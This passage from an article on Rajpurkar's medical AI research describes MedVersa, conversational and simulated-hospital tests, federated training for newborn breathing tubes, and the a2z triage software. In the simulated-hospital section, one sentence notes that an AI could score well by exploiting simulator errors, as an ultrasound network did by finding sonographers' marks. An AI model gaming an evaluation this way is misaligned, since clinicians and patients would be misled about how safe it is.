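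MedVersa was the laboratory's attempt to build such a model for medical images. *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024) first described the model, and *NEJM AI* published the paper in March 2026. MedVersa's central part is a large language model that receives images and a written request. The language model writes text answers, such as reports, itself, but passes tasks like outlining an organ or drawing a box around a fracture to a separate vision component. It learns during training when to do each. Developers can add further components without redesigning the whole system.

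The team trained MedVersa on 13 million annotated examples covering 11 tasks. The tasks include writing reports, answering questions about an image, comparing a patient's older and newer X-rays, classifying diseases, and finding or outlining structures. In the 2024 version of the study, MedVersa beat the best specialised systems on nine of the tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Measure | MedVersa | Competing system |
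|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the findings of a chest X-ray | BLEU-4 | 17.8 | 14.2 (Microsoft's MAIRA-1) |
| The same task | RadGraph | 28.0 | 26.7 (Google's Med-PaLM M) |
| Classifying 33 chest conditions | F1 | 0.615 | 0.580 |
| Locating 33 chest conditions | Overlap | 0.303 | 0.278 |
| Classifying skin lesions | F1 | 0.772 | 0.750 |

A report scores higher on BLEU-4 when it shares more runs of up to four words with the radiologist's report, and higher on RadGraph when it states more of the same findings and relations between them. Overlap is the area the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. MedVersa beat its competitor on overlap, but on average its boxes matched the correct ones rather poorly.

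Training on visual and language tasks together also helped. Adding visual tasks, such as outlining and locating, to language tasks improved performance by 4.1% on average, and adding language tasks to visual ones improved it by 3.3%. This supports the main argument for a generalist model, that what it learns from one task is useful for another.

Word overlap with a human report is a poor measure of whether a report is safe to use, so radiologists' opinions matter more. According to the Rajpurkar Lab, radiologists judged MedVersa's chest X-ray reports clinically equivalent to human ones in 64% of cases overall and in 91% of cases where the X-ray was normal. The figure for abnormal X-rays, where there is more to report, must therefore be below 64%. It would be 37% if half of the X-rays had been normal. Using the model for normal X-rays could still save a good deal of time, but only if someone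 can reliably tell which ones are normal.

MedVersa is also less general than its name suggests. Most of its training images were X-rays, with fewer skin images and CT scans and no MRI scans. Outside the chest, Zhou and colleagues tested it on classifying and outlining skin lesions and on outlining abdominal organs in CT scans. It outlined the organs about as well as a specialised program. It did not write reports on CT scans of the abdomen or head, which take a radiologist far longer than a chest X-ray.

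The laboratory has since turned to CT as well. In May 2026 it launched a public competition in which programs must find the place on a chest CT scan that each sentence of a report refers to. Experts marked up the 3,492 scans in the dataset. The format is similar to SQuAD's, but uses regions of the body instead of spans of text.

### Testing AI in conversation and in a simulated hospital

CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, tests whether language models can obtain a patient's important symptoms and results, as a doctor has to. Medical exam questions usually provide these in one paragraph, already picked out. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* gives the framework's full name as Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine.

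The method starts with an ordinary written case, which the model under test doesn't see. A second language model reads the case and plays the patient, answering only what the first one asks. The first model must decide what to ask and when to stop, and then give a diagnosis. Another model marks the result, and human experts check samples of the conversations and the marking. The models did worse in conversation than when they read the full case. Since each model had the same patients in both situations, the drop comes from failing to ask for the right information or to put it together over several turns, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

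In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, a separate group tested models on questions from neurosurgery board exams. The group adapted the method for patients who are confused or unconscious and can't describe their symptoms, and gave the models access to examination and test results. Accuracy again fell when the models had to hold a conversation.

The models in the original study, such as GPT-4, are several generations old by late 2026, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. A simulated patient is also easier to interview than many real ones, who forget things, mix up dates or play down what worries them. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with a newer model and compare the two scores.

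CRAFT-MD ends with the diagnosis, but in a hospital each decision changes what happens next. In a March 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Luo and colleagues proposed the Clinical Environment Simulator, a digital hospital where an AI's decisions would alter the later condition of simulated patients. If the AI sent a patient with an infection home, for example, that patient might return the next day much sicker, and the AI would have to deal with the result. A fixed set of questions can't test this because the questions don't change with the AI's answers.

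*Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* had already called for detailed simulations of clinical work, like those for self-driving cars. The difficulty is making the simulated patients respond correctly, because hospital records show what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened after a different one. An AI system could therefore score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, much as the ultrasound network did by finding the sonographers' crosses. Luo and colleagues' paper is a proposal, and the laboratory is still recruiting researchers to build the full hospital.

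### Breathing tubes in newborns

The laboratory's largest international project deals with a much smaller task, checking the position of breathing tubes. Patients who can't breathe on their own may need an endotracheal tube, which runs through the mouth or nose into the windpipe. If the tip goes too deep, it can enter one lung and leave the other without air. Doctors check the tube's position on a chest X-ray, usually by measuring the distance from its tip to the carina, where the windpipe divides. Between 7% and 15.5% of tubes are in the wrong place, according to Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA*.

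MAIDA, short for Medical AI Data for All, is the laboratory's project to gather medical images from around the world. Its first large study of the tubes covered 2,313 adults at 23 hospitals in 12 countries. Each hospital retrained a model on about 50 of its own X-rays and passed the model, but not the images, to the next hospital. This is a form of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after its original training. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025) reported that the average error in the measured distance fell from 16.4 to 10.6 millimetres.

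Newborns are a harder case because their windpipes are short. Yesil (2026) notes in *AI model adapts adult X-rays for neonates* that a breathing tube one centimetre out of place is a minor problem in an adult but can cause a collapsed lung or fatal airway damage in a newborn. Fewer than one in five commercial AI products for radiology are cleared for use in children. Vishwanatha Rao of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the study's lead authors, said in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI erkennt Lage von Beatmungsschläuchen bei Säuglingen nach zusätzlichem Training genauer* (2026) that this is because children are not small adults and developers train most models on adults.

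The newborn study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in October 2026. Rao, Emma Chen, Agustina Saenz and their colleagues worked with 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries and territories. They started with a model trained on X-rays of adults in intensive care. The first unit retrained it on 50 X-rays of its own newborns and sent the updated model to the second, which did the same, and so on through all 30. No unit shared its images. The team compared the final model with the original and with models that each unit had retrained only on its own X-rays.

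| Average error (cm) | Adult study | Newborn study |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.64 | 4.30 |
| Retrained at one hospital only | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Passed from hospital to hospital | 1.06 | 0.67 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the adult figures refer to the distance from the tube's tip to the carina, while Yesil describes the newborn figures as errors in locating anatomical landmarks. Both columns show the AI's error in reading the X-ray. The study did not change how doctors placed the tubes.

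Passing the model along lowered the error at 29 of the 30 units and improved the detection of dangerously deep tubes at 27 of them. About 3 of the 3.6 centimetres of improvement in newborns came from retraining on 50 local images, because the adult model was so far off that training on almost any newborn X-rays helped. But the remaining 0.6 centimetres is a large distance in a newborn's windpipe. A unit with only 50 suitable X-rays could not have gained it alone, whereas the model had been trained on 1,500 by the end of the chain.

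An average error of 0.67 centimetres still leaves little margin of safety in the smallest babies. The study also used old X-rays, so it can't show whether doctors who use the model would correct more tubes or whether fewer newborns would be harmed. The laboratory has released the code and the model, so other hospitals can run a trial to find out.

### Open data and privacy

Rajpurkar has favoured public data since SQuAD and CheXpert. The Rajpurkar Lab argues that hospitals rarely share images because of security concerns, the cost of the technology and contracts that tie them to one supplier. Developers therefore train most medical AI on data from a few hospitals, and it may work badly for patients elsewhere. Skin-disease programs, for example, did much worse on darker skin until developers retrained them on more varied images. MAIDA is meant to address this by collecting images from many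 countries, removing details that identify patients, and publishing the images. With the company Gradient Health, the laboratory has also released ReXGradient-160K, one of the largest public sets of chest X-rays.

The main objection is privacy. A medical image can still reveal personal information after the patient's name and date of birth are removed. CheXzero's developers found that a version of their network could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.936, though they hadn't trained it to do so. Sex alone doesn't identify a patient, but someone who combines several such clues with other records may be able to. A hospital also can't take an image back once thousands of people have downloaded it, and many patients never agreed to have their images published.

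The newborn study weakens one argument for open data, since 30 units improved a model together without publishing or exchanging any X-rays. Privacy is still not perfect, because a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the data it learned from. Outsiders also have to trust each hospital's labels when the images stay inside 30 hospitals. Luke Oakden-Rayner could discover the faulty labels in the NIH collection only because the images were public. Passing models around is therefore a good way to adapt a system to new patients, but a public test set is still better for finding out whether it works.

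### A robot that holds the thread

The Assist programme has produced one early result. When a surgeon closes a wound, an assistant usually grasps the loose thread after each stitch and pulls it out of the way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, taught this movement to a cheap robot arm with 160 demonstrations, less than an hour of recorded motion. In controlled tests, the best of four control programs grasped the thread in 75% of attempts, but only in 50% when the team removed the blue surgical drape and left the cluttered room in view. When a surgeon sewed a silicone pad, it succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches. This rate was higher partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do with human assistants. The team has not yet tried the robot on living tissue.

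## Work with Eric Topol, doctors' use of AI, and a2z Radiology AI

When Rajpurkar was choosing a field in which to apply his AI skills, he knew very little about medicine. He read *The Creative Destruction of Medicine* by the cardiologist Eric Topol, which described opportunities that doctors had barely begun to use, such as remote monitoring and replacing the stethoscope with ultrasound. He told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that if he ever thought the field had run out of problems, he should go back to the book.

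Topol founded and directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute in California, and has written several other books, including *Deep Medicine* (2019). He and Rajpurkar have since become regular co-authors. Besides the proposal for generalist medical AI, they worked on a review of clinical trials, two pieces on how doctors and AI should divide their work, and a *Nature* article by Rao, Hla and colleagues (2025) about generative AI for reading medical images.

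In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed randomised trials, which assign patients or doctors by chance to care with or without AI. Their search covered trials from January 2018 to mid-November 2023 and found 86, including 63 published since 2021, according to Insight's *Theory to Therapy* (2024). Of the 86, 37 were in gastroenterology and only 11 in radiology, although companies were already selling 119 AI products for radiology in 2020. The United States and China each accounted for about 30% of the trials.

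Seventy of the 86 trials had a positive result on their main measure, usually how well doctors detected disease. The true success rate is probably lower, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials and, as LinksMedicus points out, the review covered only published results in English. Most of the trials also involved only one centre each. The field still needs large, multi-hospital trials that measure survival and quality of life.

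### What radiologists do with the AI's answer

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how radiologists use an AI's predictions. Rajpurkar is the fourth author. His co-authors include Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz, economists at MIT, and Alex Moehring, who worked at MIT before moving to the University of Pennsylvania. A first version of the paper appeared in 2023.

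Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was the CheXpert network, which used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists rated the likelihood of each finding on a slider and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

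In the largest group, each radiologist read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each condition. The Vietnamese group read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. A smaller group read 50 cases first without AI and then with it. The team set the correct answers by averaging the opinions of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai.

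For the two broad findings in the main analysis, the AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88. In practice, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but on average they were no more accurate and took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

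The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often it makes a given prediction for patients with the disease than for those without it. The model is

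$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

Someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly has $b = d = 1$. The team estimated $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88 for these radiologists, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight, an error called automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. The final odds should be $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, or a 50% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 30%.

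Automation neglect wastes some of the AI's help, but it can't explain why AI made some readings worse, since a radiologist who moves part of the way in the right direction still ends up closer. The second error is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same X-ray. Say a disease affects 10% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 30%. That would normally be a reason for more concern. But if a radiologist has already seen the same shadow and put the chance at 50%, the AI's lower figure may be a reason to reduce that estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, while someone reasoning correctly would have lowered them.

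The team then calculated who should judge each case, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. In most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, so better training could change this result. The participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, which is less practice than using a system every day and finding out when it was wrong. The experiment used an early system that gave only probabilities, and newer ones may be easier to work with.

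If AI helps some radiologists and harms others, a hospital might give it only to those it helps. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify those radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which covered 140 of the participants, 324 patients and 15 findings. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI reduced the average error of the radiologist it helped most by 1.4 points and increased that of the one it harmed most by 1.3. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

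Weaker radiologists didn't reliably benefit more either, though a simple analysis suggests that they do. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. To avoid counting that improvement as a benefit of AI, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The AI's accuracy mattered more. Its errors made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual findings.

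### The case for separate roles

Rajpurkar and Topol presented this research to the public in "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now", an essay in *The New York Times* on 2 February 2025. In the excerpts in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they write that most of the medical community expected doctors and AI to do best together, but that in a growing number of studies, AI alone outperforms doctors even when the doctors use it. They conclude that handing out AI tools and expecting care to improve doesn't work, and that medical training will have to adapt.

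They also suggest, in a passage that MIT News quotes, that doctors are uncomfortable with AI and doubt its usefulness. The experiment only partly supports this. In its closing survey, just 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Most were willing to use the AI's predictions, but they misjudged how much to change their own and sometimes changed them in the wrong direction.

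One reader of Topol's newsletter replied that the right combination also depends on the setting, since an emergency department works differently from a radiology department. Topol answered that they could only do so much in 900 words.

They wrote at greater length in *Radiology* that July, in "Beyond Assistance". The article proposes role separation, in which AI and the radiologist do distinct parts of the work rather than judging the same case together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the article's three arrangements.

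In the **AI-first** approach, the AI prepares the case, for example by collecting relevant facts from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. A summary by Kent Hospitals mentions a study in which GPT-4 wrote the patient histories for CT requests. Its histories included the original cancer diagnosis 99.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the usual ones. This could well help radiologists, since having the patient's history improved accuracy in the experiment with the economists. But if the AI omits or invents a fact, the radiologist may have no reason to check. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol think AI must become much better at handling such information before hospitals use it widely. Rajpurkar also gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays overnight. If a radiologist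 then reads the same X-rays with the AI's conclusions in view, the roles are no longer separate.

In the **doctor-first** approach, the radiologist reads the scan, and the AI then writes the report, summarises the conclusions or suggests follow-up. The AI can't sway or correct the radiologist's reading, so a tumour that the radiologist misses will also be missing from the report. The AI can also add mistakes. In one study that Kent Hospitals mentions, a language model that turned radiologists' findings into conclusions had a precision of 84%. The radiologist therefore has to check the text, which uses up some of the time saved.

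**Case allocation.** Software assigns some cases to AI alone, some to radiologists alone, and the rest to both. For example, AI might clear normal scans, or a patient's risk might determine how many radiologists read a scan. Rajpurkar and Topol favour this arrangement, and the economists' calculations also support it. In Europe, a program called ChestLink already reports some normal chest X-rays by itself. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading work. However, a radiologist still read every mammogram and could see the risk score, so the trial doesn't show that AI can safely clear scans alone.

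The main danger of case allocation is that no doctor checks a scan the AI has wrongly cleared. If the AI recognised 99% of 1,000 abnormal X-rays, ten patients would wrongly get a clean report. Radiologists also miss abnormalities, perhaps more often, but it is clearer who is responsible when they do.

Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between the arrangements to "often blur", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. They want hospitals to run pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also propose certifying AI systems much as hospitals train young doctors, with limited duties at first and more responsibility as a system proves safe.

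### Who should have the final say

Medical organisations want doctors to keep the final judgement. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it thinks AI should assist doctors, and that the American College of Physicians holds that AI should not replace doctors' decisions. These are general positions, not replies to Rajpurkar and Topol, and they conflict with the proposal only where AI clears a scan by itself. When AI prepares the records or writes up the report, the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

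The best argument for keeping doctors involved is that they know things the AI doesn't, which the radiologist experiment supports. But doctors who have the final say may also make bad use of that power. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 journal article that argues for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors, cites a study in which skilled clinicians' accuracy fell by almost half when they used AI, because they gave up correct judgements when it disagreed. This is automation bias, the opposite of the neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found. Both errors can happen when a doctor and an AI judge the same case, so the cited study also supports separating their roles.

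Others would give AI more independence than Rajpurkar and Topol do. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They cited a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results when people were better at the task but did worse than AI alone when AI was better. They acknowledged that most of the evidence for medical AI comes from simulated cases. Two of the co-authors have financial interests. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Khosla Ventures, which has the essay on its website, has also invested in a2z.

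Rajpurkar has taken a middle position since at least 2023, when the hosts of NEJM AI Grand Rounds followed up on Ng's tweet by asking him whether AI would replace doctors. He was certain that software would learn to write a report from an image within a few years, and that it would make very good decisions whenever a task was well defined and it had all the information a doctor has. But doctors also talk to patients and use information that nobody records, and he expected their work to shift towards those parts of the job.

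His 2025 proposal goes further and would let AI handle some cases from start to finish. But he and Topol wrote that, on current evidence, complete automation was not the best solution. Rajpurkar told RSNA that the discussion would change once AI could handle the same range of tasks as a senior medical resident, but that it could not yet do so.

### a2z Radiology AI

Rajpurkar founded a2z Radiology AI in 2024 with Samir Rajpurkar, its chief executive. Its first product, a2z-Unified-Triage, checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for seven urgent findings. Americans have more than 20 million of these scans a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software on 24 November 2025 under the number K252366.

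This is triage software. It gives a yes or no for each finding, in about 58 seconds per scan on average, so that the hospital's system can move suspected emergencies up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis. The company tested the software on 675 past scans from 12 sites in five states. Two radiologists set the correct answers, and a third decided when they disagreed. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) reproduces the FDA summary with the results:

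| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 0.985 | 92.2 | 95.8 |
| Acute pancreatitis (inflamed pancreas) | 0.994 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Unruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm (bulge in the main artery) | 0.995 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Acute diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 0.995 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Hydronephrosis (kidney swollen with urine) | 0.976 | 89.7 | 92.9 |
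| Small bowel obstruction | not given | 88.9 | 98.1 |
| Free air (gas outside the bowel, often from a hole in it) | not given | 89.3 | 88.6 |

The sensitivities and specificities are for the "balanced" setting, except for hydronephrosis, which has only a high-sensitivity setting. Each result is good on its own, but false alarms add up over seven findings. If the errors were unrelated, about 29% of scans with none of the seven findings would trigger at least one alarm, or about 24% with the strictest setting available for each finding. The true figure may be lower, since one confusing scan can cause several errors at once. Moving a quarter of healthy patients up the list would leave less of an advantage for those who are ill. The test measured the software's accuracy and speed, but not whether patients got treatment sooner.

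The FDA cleared the software as substantially equivalent to an existing product that flags bleeding on head CT scans. It also approved a plan that lets a2z retrain the software without a new application, provided each new version passes set tests before release. A competing product soon followed. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026) records that the FDA cleared a body CT product from the company Aidoc, covering 11 indications, on 7 January 2026.

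After its own clearance, a2z raised $4.5 million in a seed round that included Khosla Ventures and SeaX Ventures, as AuntMinnie's *A2z raises $4.5M in seed round for CT triage system* reports. The company planned to use the money for commercial deployment in 2026 and for further research.

The company is also working on software that drafts reports. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, it presented a study in which AI prepared preliminary reports for abdomen-pelvis CT scans. With AI, reporting time fell by 17.8% and mental demand by 22.4%, while radiologists' confidence rose by 14.8%. These figures don't measure accuracy, and greater confidence is useful only if the reports are right. Because radiologists see the AI's findings in the draft, this product is closer to the assistance that Rajpurkar and Topol criticise than to role separation.

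Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in how hospitals divide work between doctors and AI, because his company, a2z, sells software for that work. The experiment with the economists first appeared in 2023, before he founded the company, but the *New York Times* essay and the *Radiology* article came afterwards. Radiology Business mentioned a2z when it covered the article, while RSNA introduced him only as a Harvard professor.

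The company also differs from what he hoped for in 2023, when he told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that people assumed companies would sell medical AI, but he imagined free, open-source tools whose code anyone could check and change. He wanted academics to test whether AI systems were safe and fair, because companies might have little incentive to investigate this, and he said industry should not influence whether such studies take place. The accuracy figures in the FDA summary for a2z-Unified-Triage come from the company's own test.
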